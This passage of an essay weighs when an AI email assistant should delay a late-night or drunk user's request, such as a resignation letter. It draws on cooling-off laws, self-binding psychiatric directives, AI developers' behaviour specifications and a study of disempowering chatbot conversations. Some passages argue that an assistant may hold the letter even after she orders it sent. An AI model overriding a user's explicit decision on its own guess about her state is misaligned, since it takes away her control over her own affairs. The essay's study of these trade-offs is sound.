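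Sellers may misremember, and only about one in ten agreed to take part. But an older survey of more than 1,400 consumers, done for the Federal Trade Commission in 1981, found no one who had used the right to cancel after buying from a door-to-door seller or at a similar sale. Few of those buyers had been unhappy within the three days. Low use alone cannot show whether the right is making sellers offer better deals or doing no good, two possibilities Sovern raises in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024).

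How sellers told buyers about the right to cancel seems to matter. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One contractor told Sovern's researchers that he avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". An assistant that schedules the letter and mentions the cancel button at 2 a.m. has done about as much as a seller who gives only a written notice. If it also tells her at half past seven that the letter is about to go, she has a fair chance to stop it.

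*Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, by the Australian researcher Paul Harrison, describes an online survey of 759 consumers in which a right to cancel did not lead people to change their minds, even when the alternative was better. Harrison proposes reversing the default, so that a contract signed under sales pressure lapses unless the buyer confirms it between 24 and 48 hours later. Holding the letter works the same way, because it won't be sent unless she confirms it in the morning, whereas a scheduled letter will be sent if she does nothing.

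Many people will do nothing, so whoever chooses the default partly chooses the outcome. Harrison's proposal suits a buyer who didn't want the encyclopedia until a salesman arrived, but it would be a much worse fit for the woman who has wanted to leave since March. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that people rarely use the right to cancel when they have had a long time to consider before signing. If the woman has been considering this since March, another night may do little except make her more afraid.

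### A rule of thumb with numbers

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and every figure in it is invented. The assistant should hold a request if

p × q × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the person is impaired, and q is the chance that she would choose differently in her settled state. The assistant must estimate p from what she writes and when she writes it. L is the loss if the choice is a mistake, and r is the share of that loss that a hold would prevent, which is less than 1 because she might send the letter from her own phone. C is the harm done by the hold itself, including the slight of being doubted.

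| Request | p | q | r | L | p × q × r × L | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | £10,000 | £1,200 | £20 | Hold |
| A £20 meal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | £20 | £2.40 | £5 | Act |
| The letter, with little sign of drink | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.8 | £10,000 | £180 | £20 | Hold |

In the first two rows, the woman is equally likely to be drunk and only the stakes differ. The true q for noodles is surely lower, which strengthens the case for ordering them. In the third row, p is only 7.5%, the chance that the invented classifier's weekday-morning flag is right, but holding is still the better choice under the rule. Stakes can therefore matter more than diagnosis, much as they do under Feinberg's variable standard.

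With these figures, however, the rule would mean holding the letter whenever the chance of impairment exceeds £20 ÷ £2,400, or about one in 120. This is a problem because almost every resignation would qualify, including those written by calm people.

The difficulty is mostly in estimating C. A cost of £20 is reasonable if holding the letter only delays the woman by seven hours and slightly undermines her dignity. But suppose there is an even chance she will lose her nerve by nine and never send it, and that leaving would be worth £10,000 to her. Holding the letter then costs her about £5,000 on average, far more than the £1,200, so the assistant should send it. The same is true if another firm's offer expires at midnight. An assistant that knows nothing about her history or her deadlines doesn't know C, and will tend to set it too low because it never sees most of the harm that holding causes.

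These errors matter less when deciding whether to ask, because a question bothers her so little. If we value the bother of one question at 50p and asking averts only a tenth of the loss, the left-hand side for the letter is still £150. For the meal it is 30p, which is too little to justify interrupting her. Her answer may also reveal the deadline or the March draft, which would help correct the other numbers.

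### Whether respect can have a price

Someone may object that the rule is wrong in principle. It counts the slight to the woman as a few pounds in C, so a large enough L will always outweigh it. But if she has a right to decide about her own job, that right is supposed to hold even when she has a lot to lose. Mill's remark that only the person herself can judge her motive for taking a risk supports this objection. If the assistant delays a sober woman because her decision is expensive, she has reason to complain even if the expected benefit was £180.

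One reply is that every policy, even sending everything at once, determines how often each kind of mistake happens, so refusing to calculate does not avoid the trade-off between them. And if it is uncertain whether the letter expresses her own choice, respect for her is a reason to find out as well as to obey.

This reply is sound, but it justifies only a brief pause to find out. It does not justify using the rule to refuse, because the assistant would then be substituting its own estimate of L for her decision. The rule therefore needs limits that do not depend on the calculation. The assistant must tell her that the letter has not gone and leave her free to send it herself. Her answer in the morning must be final. The assistant should also have some sign that she in particular is impaired, since otherwise high stakes alone would be enough to deny competent people the presumption in their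 favour. This last limit rules out holding the letters written after breakfast, even if the calculation favours holding them.

The choice is harder if the assistant tells the woman that the letter will wait until nine and she replies, "No, send it now." Always giving way would reduce the hold to a request for confirmation, but never giving way would mean overruling her for seven hours. If the late hour is the only reason to doubt her judgment, the assistant should do as she says. If she has just described six glasses of wine and an argument, and can still send the letter herself, waiting is easier to defend. But she has already said what she wants, so the assistant is no longer waiting just to find that out. It is relying on a guess that she will want something else in the morning. She would have much less reason to complain if she had asked it, while sober, to hold letters in this situation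 even if she objected.

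## Instructions given in advance for one's own bad moments

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, orders them to tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him even if he begs. When he hears the song he does beg, and they tie him tighter. The woman with the resignation letter could have given her assistant a similar order beforehand, while she was sober.

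Advance instructions are puzzling because, as Jon Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* points out, seemingly nobody could have a motive for throwing away options. The economist Thomas Schelling describes the exception in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*. A person has to decide something at a particular moment, and she knows her preferences will have changed by then. If she could decide early and prevent a later change of mind, she would make a different choice from the one she knows she will make at that moment.

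Schelling's examples include panic, spending binges, sexual arousal and diving off a high board. The diving example shows that the earlier self isn't always the cautious one. The frightened woman who wrote the March draft is like the diver. In March, she could have told the assistant to send the letter on the first of April even if she later pleaded with it not to.

People have long given such instructions about their own drinking. Seneca mentions Romans who knew that wine made them rash and told their servants to take them away from the party.

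### Arithmetic, betting bans and birth plans

Gmail's Mail Goggles was a mild version of such an instruction. The Google engineer who wrote it, Jon Perlow, had once sent a former girlfriend a message suggesting that they get back together, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). The Scholarly Kitchen (2008) reported that users who signed up had to solve five simple arithmetic problems in 60 seconds to send email between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. on weekends. The problems appeared after the user clicked send.

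Mail Goggles users had to pass a test they had chosen while sober, and anyone who passed could send whatever she liked. Users could also change the hours when the test applied, as Perlow (2008) explained in *Gmail Labs*, so a determined drunk could presumably have changed them and sent the message anyway.

Gamblers can bind themselves more tightly through self-exclusion schemes. A gambler asks a casino or betting site to refuse his bets for a fixed period, often six months or more, and he usually cannot cancel early. The ban applies whatever state he is in, so nobody has to judge when he is acting on a craving. But it also blocks small bets he would have enjoyed and never regretted.

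A birth plan is not normally binding. If a woman writes that she would like to avoid an epidural but asks for one during labour, the midwives should follow her later request as long as she can still decide. The hot–cold gap makes this sensible, particularly for a first baby, because she wrote the plan without having felt the pain.

### Self-binding directives in the Netherlands

These arrangements are most developed in psychiatry. A self-binding directive is an instruction that a person gives while well, asking others to override that person's later wishes in a foreseen state. It is particularly useful for people with bipolar disorder, who may spend a great deal of money and refuse treatment during a manic episode. Doctors can usually compel treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, but Matthé Scholten, an ethicist at Ruhr University Bochum, explains that the social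 and financial damage often comes earlier (2023).

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with specific laws on these directives. The first, the *Wet van 20 november 2006 tot wijziging van de Wet bijzondere opnemingen*, amended the law on compulsory admission and took effect in 2008. Anyone aged 16 or over and able to decide about treatment could draw up a directive with a psychiatrist from the hospital concerned. It described the circumstances in which the patient wanted to be admitted, what treatment he would receive and how long it would last, up to six weeks. A second psychiatrist, who had recently examined the patient but wasn't treating him, had to confirm that the patient understood the consequences. The directive was valid for a year, and the patient could renew it.

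If the circumstances arose and the patient refused to come in, his psychiatrist or a person he had named could start proceedings. An uninvolved psychiatrist examined him, and a judge had to rule within five days of the prosecutor's application. The patient did not have to be dangerous. The hospital could impose only the treatment described in the directive, and had to discharge him as soon as he could again reasonably judge his own interests. He could also complain if the hospital failed to give him the treatment he had asked for.

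To revoke the directive, the patient needed a fresh opinion from an uninvolved psychiatrist, unless the psychiatrist who had drawn it up with him agreed. A new law replaced these rules in 2020. According to a fact sheet by Fivoor (2020), a Dutch mental health provider, the patient must now also state when compulsory care should end, the judge rules within three working days, and revoking a directive follows the same procedure as making one. That procedure includes a doctor's assessment of capacity, so a patient in the middle of an episode cannot revoke the directive without being assessed.

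The rules for self-binding directives protect patients from mistakes but make the directives hard to use. Berghmans and van der Zanden argued in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules threaten the power these directives should give patients. Very few people have one. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed on the need to act at once, but the authorisation did not arrive within three days. In another case, a patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but the ward learned of it only a week later.

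Most of those interviewed still thought the directives worthwhile, though people who took the trouble to make one are likely to approve of them. Some saw an unexpected benefit. The policy expert said that merely having a directive gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

A much larger group answered a British survey in 2017, although they had no such law to use and were judging only the idea. Researchers asked people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK whether others should respect a person's care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

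Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the written reasons that 565 of them gave:

| View of self-binding | People | Most common reasons or concerns |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89%); practical benefits such as getting treatment (13%) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems in writing or applying a directive (97%) |
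| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (51%); thinking while ill can be valid (40%); loss of rights or respect (40%) |

One supporter of such instructions had already given staff permission to detain her and wrote that "It gives back the power to me." An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another opponent said that she enjoyed her manic periods and got important things done in them, but that her behaviour was most destructive when she was depressed. She feared that a psychiatrist would press her to accept treatment for both states.

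The response rate was only about 6%, and the question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. But many respondents knew the subject from experience. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained involuntarily. Using the same survey, Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) found in *Why have I not been told about this?* that 88% wanted to plan their care in advance and 64% had not done so.

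### Why the earlier self should bind the later one

The earlier self's authority cannot come from having spoken first, because a later wish ordinarily overrides an earlier one. If a diner orders soup and then asks for salad, the waiter brings salad. Odysseus at the mast is the same person who gave the order, and he now knows something he didn't know then, because he has heard the song. The legal scholar Aditi Bagchi argues in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* that people continually revise their values and plans, so binding commitments favour their older values over their updated ones. She regards this fickleness as a valuable feature of moral agents.

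One answer appeals to global autonomy. If a person governs her life through long-term plans, as Pugh holds, she may give up a particular choice to protect one of them. Odysseus plans to get home to Ithaca, and the ropes serve that plan. *Binding the Self* (2023) specifies that the earlier instruction has authority only if it expresses the values the person still holds at the later time better than her later words do. On this view, the crew are acting on values Odysseus still holds, because he wants to see his wife even while he shouts to be untied. If he had stopped caring about Ithaca, they would have no right to hold him to the order.

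This answer is hard to apply, because someone must judge which of two sincere statements better fits the person's values. It is also open to abuse in the way Berlin feared.

Most of the survey's respondents instead answered that the later self is impaired, not merely different. If a patient cannot weigh the consequences of refusing treatment, her refusal is not a competent decision that competes with her earlier one. This answer avoids ranking her values, but it applies only when she lacks capacity, and then the law may already allow others to decide for her, so the directive seems to add little. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that people usually intend these contracts for a time when the patient will most likely still be legally competent.

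Many laws on compulsory psychiatric treatment depend on risk rather than capacity. A manic patient may lose the ability to decide about treatment well before she is dangerous enough for doctors to detain her, and an advance directive can authorise help during that interval. Hindley and colleagues describe a proposal under which the patient, her family and a clinician who knows her write down in advance how she in particular loses capacity, since her early signs might mean nothing in someone else.

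An assistant has no such interval. Many people who write angry email at midnight would pass a capacity test, and the assistant couldn't administer one anyway. It has to rely mainly on the answer from global autonomy, which is harder to apply and so supports only light binding.

### When the earlier self gets it wrong

People may change their minds between writing a directive and needing it. One respondent who opposed the idea worried that she might change hers and forget to update the document. An expiry date and easy revocation on good days address most such cases. They don't help someone who changes her mind for a good reason during an episode, since nobody will believe her until it is over.

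The hot–cold gap raises another objection to advance instructions, which is strongest when the person has never been in the state she is planning for. Odysseus had never heard the Sirens and had to trust Circe's warning, but most people with bipolar disorder have been through several episodes and lived with the results. One Dutch patient said she learned more each time she became ill, and had added details to her instructions about which medicines she could accept. An instruction from someone who has been in both states several times deserves more weight than one from someone who can only imagine the bad moment.

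A more serious objection is that others may act on the directive when the bad moment has not arrived. Another patient in the Dutch study had written that "a bit of excitement" was acceptable, but found it hard to tell where that ended and early mania began. Caution also leads to errors. One woman's sister called to say the woman was unwell, and staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear the sister had been right.

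The trigger should be something other than the person's objection, or the reasoning becomes circular, as in Feinberg's example of Mr Roe. Odysseus's crew could safely ignore his pleas because they knew when the ship had passed the island.

### "Never send work email for me after midnight"

Suppose the woman gives her assistant this instruction on a Monday morning. At 12.40 on Friday night she writes, "Ignore what I said on Monday. Send this to my manager now."

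Her instruction takes effect at a set time, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether she is drunk, and if she is sober she can't complain that it misjudged her. This avoids the hardest problem with such instructions in psychiatry, which is deciding whether the person is impaired. But the time is only a rough guide to her state of mind. The instruction will also stop her from telling a colleague at half past midnight that the payroll system has failed, even if she is sober.

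In Monday's instruction, she also never said what to do if she later objected, which was the most important part of Odysseus's order. She may have meant to bind herself after sending something angry the week before. Or she may only have wanted her colleagues to stop thinking that she works at night, which is an ordinary preference she is free to change, like the soup. The assistant should therefore remind her of Monday's instruction and ask once whether she still wants to send the letter. If she says yes, the instruction alone doesn't give the assistant authority to refuse. Any further reason to wait would have to come from the letter and from what she has told the assistant about her evening.

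The assistant could have avoided this doubt by asking a few questions on Monday:

| What to settle | Monday's instruction | A version that could bind her |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | After midnight | Midnight to 7 a.m. in her own time zone |
| Who judges that it has arrived | Nobody needs to | The clock; the assistant makes no guess about drink |
| Which requests it covers | All work email | Email to her manager or about leaving her job, but not urgent operational messages |
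| How long it lasts | "Never" | Each hold ends at 7 a.m.; the rule expires after three months unless she renews it |
| How she revokes it | Unclear | At once during the day; from 7 a.m. if she asks at night |
| What happens if she objects | Unclear | The assistant still waits, tells her so and keeps the draft |

If she had agreed to the fuller version, the assistant should hold Friday's letter even though she orders it not to, because she foresaw this order and said how to treat it. The hold lasts a little over six hours, and she can still send the letter from her own phone. If the assistant mistakenly applies the rule when she is sober, it harms her far less than a wrongful admission harms a patient.

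Even then, the assistant has to consider what the rule was for. Suppose she made it to stop herself from attacking colleagues in anger, and on Friday she wants to accept a new post inside the company before the offer expires at one o'clock. The rule covers this message because it is to her manager, but sending it fits the values behind the rule better than holding it. By the test in *Binding the Self*, Monday's instruction has no authority over this message. But a clever and angry person can describe almost any email as an exception. It would be safer for her to name the exceptions on Monday, such as any message with a deadline that the assistant can see in an earlier email.

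She may not be calm on Monday either. If she made the rule an hour after reading what she had sent on Sunday night, shame could have led her to make it much too broad. The Dutch law addresses this risk by requiring a doctor to check the patient's capacity before the directive takes effect. An assistant could show her the rule again on Wednesday and ask whether she still wants it.

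## What AI developers and regulators now prescribe

Whether an assistant would keep a rule like Monday's depends partly on how its developer has trained it to handle conflicting instructions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a later message normally replaces an earlier one of equal authority that it contradicts. The woman gave both instructions as a user, so Friday's "Send this to my manager now" would override Monday's rule, perhaps even if she had agreed to the fuller version, which covered the possibility that she would object.

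OpenAI also wants an assistant to agree on a "scope of autonomy" with the user before a complex task, covering what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The assistant must stay within that scope even if going further seems better for the user. A user could agree to a scope that excludes emailing her manager after midnight, but she can also change it, even while drunk. Scopes protect users from an assistant that does too much, so they do little for a user who wants protection from instructions she gives while impaired.

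### The letter under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic. The Model Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision.

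OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending email, spending money and deleting files. The assistant should minimize side effects and prefer actions it can easily reverse. In one example, a user asks it to delete six months of promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead.

This caution applies less to the resignation letter than it might seem, because an assistant needs approval for steps that go beyond a request, but not for steps logically necessary to carry it out. The woman asked the assistant to send the letter, so on a literal reading of this rule it should tell her what it is doing and send it. OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically.

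The assistant should ask before doing anything with serious consequences if an instruction seems to conflict with what it otherwise believes the user wants, or if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not". It is therefore more likely to ask her if it remembers her message from June about missing her team. An assistant with no memory of her would see no conflict, so two assistants following the same rules could treat the same 2 a.m. request differently, even though she is equally drunk in both cases.

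OpenAI's rules are clearer about what the assistant may not do. By default it may not mislead the user about its own actions, so it could not hold the letter and tell her it had sent it. It also may not steer her by emphasising some facts and leaving out others, such as by showing her the June message but not the March draft. However, a company that builds a product on the model can explicitly override the rule against misleading users.

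### Sleeplessness and mania

The Spec addresses some impaired states through a root rule that forbids the assistant to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania. In the example of mania, a user reports feeling incredible after "two nights of no sleep" and getting closer to universal truths, and asks for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow. In the recommended reply, the assistant points out that the user has slept very little and may be making a big decision impulsively. It suggests resting and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts, and it doesn't list any flights.

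This is quite a strong response to a request as reversible as a search, though the talk of universal truths helps to justify it. The woman who has been awake for thirty hours finishing the accounts shows none of the elation, and an assistant that learned from this example to react to sleeplessness alone would badly misread her. She is more like a programmer in another of OpenAI's examples, who is still hunting for a bug late at night after hours of work. In that example, the assistant keeps helping and asks whether he would like to carry on or take a break.

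OpenAI also limits how early the assistant should step in. An assistant watching live video should say nothing when the user walks away from a lit stove, but should speak up once dark smoke rises from the pan. A similar threshold would suit late-night requests, but drunkenness is much harder to recognise than smoke, and there is no warning sign before an email does its damage.

If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This is sensible for most dangerous requests, but when someone wants to resign, inaction amounts to choosing that the person stays in the job, at least for the night.

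None of these provisions mentions alcohol. OpenAI has revised the Spec since October 2025, most recently on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list August changes on teenagers' relationships with assistants, false premises in users' questions, and how models describe their own abilities and limits, but none on drunk or exhausted adults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. It is also partly an aspiration, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October edition that its models do not yet fully follow it.

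### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its assistant Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it is meant to shape what Claude does as well as to inform the public.

The constitution relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. It asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity endangers only the person doing it, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. Resigning is legal and mostly affects the woman herself, so this principle supports sending the letter.

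Two other principles support a pause. The first is that Claude should take particular care before destructive actions, because stopping to ask a human is most likely to be worthwhile then. The second is that whether someone's reliance on Claude is healthy depends partly on whether she would endorse it on reflection. This is close to asking about her settled disposition, but the principle was written for habits of reliance. It is much harder to apply to a single order at 2 a.m., when the person who would have to reflect is drunk.

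These principles do not specifically address drink or exhaustion, so Claude has to judge whether six glasses of wine weaken the case for favouring her autonomy, and two versions of Claude could reasonably reach different answers. OpenAI's literal rule about necessary steps is more predictable, but partly because it does not take her condition into account.

### Regretted messages in 1.5 million conversations

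*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies how often conversations with Claude could lead people away from their own values. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Actions others take on her behalf also count, which would include an email an assistant sends for her.

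They define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not preferences that appear in only one. They also distinguish what happens to someone from what she is able to do. In their example, a person who cares about a forest has no time to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an assistant to draft one. The comment she submits misstates her position and so is not in line with her values, although she could still have written an accurate one. In this report's terms, her local autonomy failed while her global autonomy remained intact.

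The researchers used Clio, a tool designed to protect users' privacy, to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations. They mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or did afterwards. They also looked for conditions that might raise the risk, such as vulnerability.

| Severe rating | Approximate rate | Number expected in 1.5 million conversations |
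|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted action | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |
| Potential for distorted beliefs | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | fewer than 1,500 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

Distorted action here means the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sometimes more than 100 times in a conversation. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users seem to have sent many of these messages with little or no change.

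Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People say similar things after a drunken night, but these users felt that the assistant's words had replaced their own, whereas the woman may feel in the morning that the wine replaced her judgment. Both could happen at once if she types a single angry line and the assistant turns it into a gracious letter of resignation.

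In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so they may be teaching assistants to do what pleases people for a few minutes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. The researchers accept another explanation for the high user ratings, that many people want to defer to somebody else.

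The study cannot show how often people came to regret what they did. The regretful users are examples, and they exclude anyone who regretted a message but did not return to the same conversation. The rated conversations come only from people who chose to rate them. Disempowering potential rose in that group between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after Anthropic released new models in May 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. The researchers therefore do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

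The study's main limitation for the case of the letter is that it examined what assistants do to users and did not set out to measure how many users were drunk or exhausted. An assistant that sent the letter exactly as the woman dictated it would be hard to place in the study's categories, because any distortion came from the wine.

### What the law requires

Recent laws on chatbots mostly concern companionship and suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring people to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. The law excludes chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or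 productivity. An assistant that only manages email would probably fall outside it, but a general chatbot that also keeps lonely people company is harder to classify.

New York's law on AI companions, which took effect two months earlier, also requires a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. It requires companions to remind adults as well as children every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

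China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address users' emotional states and dependence more directly. In a December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed that providers assess both and intervene when users show extreme emotions or addiction. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide. The draft applied to services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. It was therefore aimed at artificial friends and partners, and it is again doubtful whether it would cover a plain email assistant.

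European law instead forbids companies to exploit people's weaknesses. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it does not list drunkenness. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is better suited to temporary impairment. In judging whether a trader has put undue pressure on a consumer, courts consider whether he knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair her judgment.

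The directive might well apply if the woman mentions her six glasses and the assistant responds by selling her a premium subscription. The Model Spec also forbids this, since the assistant may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. But an assistant that sends in her resignation gains nothing from her condition, so a ban on exploitation would not stop it.

### Too intrusive or too lax

Critics who say such rules make assistants intrusive have a good case against any general duty to assess emotions. A provider has to examine every user to find the few in an extreme state, and its guesses will often be wrong. It may also store a note that the woman seemed drunk or distraught on a particular night, which her employer might later want to see.

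The figures from Claude strengthen the objection. Even if every conversation with severe potential for distorted action involved a severely vulnerable user, only 1 in 20 conversations with severely vulnerable users would have that potential. An assistant that questioned people's decisions whenever they seemed severely vulnerable would therefore do so where that potential was absent at least 19 times in 20. The study did find that disempowering potential was more common when users were vulnerable, but vulnerability alone is a poor reason to doubt what someone asks for.

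The same objection has little force against the American laws, at least for adults who ask an assistant to do something, because an assistant can give a reminder every three hours without guessing anyone's mood. But such a reminder would not help the woman, whose whole exchange with the assistant may last a minute.

The opposite complaint, that the rules leave impulsive requests unchecked, fits her situation better. No chatbot law described here would clearly delay the letter, and OpenAI's rule about necessary steps would normally allow the assistant to send it. The regretted messages show that some harm of this general kind occurs, and the high ratings suggest that companies will not discover it by asking users at the time how satisfied they are. But nobody has measured how often people regret what an assistant sent for them at night, so the evidence cannot show that the harm is common enough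 to justify delaying their messages.

A milder measure is justified. A developer could have its assistant ask one question before any personal message that would be hard to take back, such as a resignation, regardless of the time or who is writing. A regulator could require this without making anyone monitor emotions. The rule would have to cover very few kinds of message so that people don't start confirming automatically, which OpenAI warns about.

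Developers could also collect the missing evidence fairly cheaply by asking a sample of users, a day and then a month after an assistant sent such a message, whether they still stood by it. The sample would need to include people who wrote at 10 a.m. as well as those who wrote at 2 a.m., since some resignations written sober also turn out to be mistakes.
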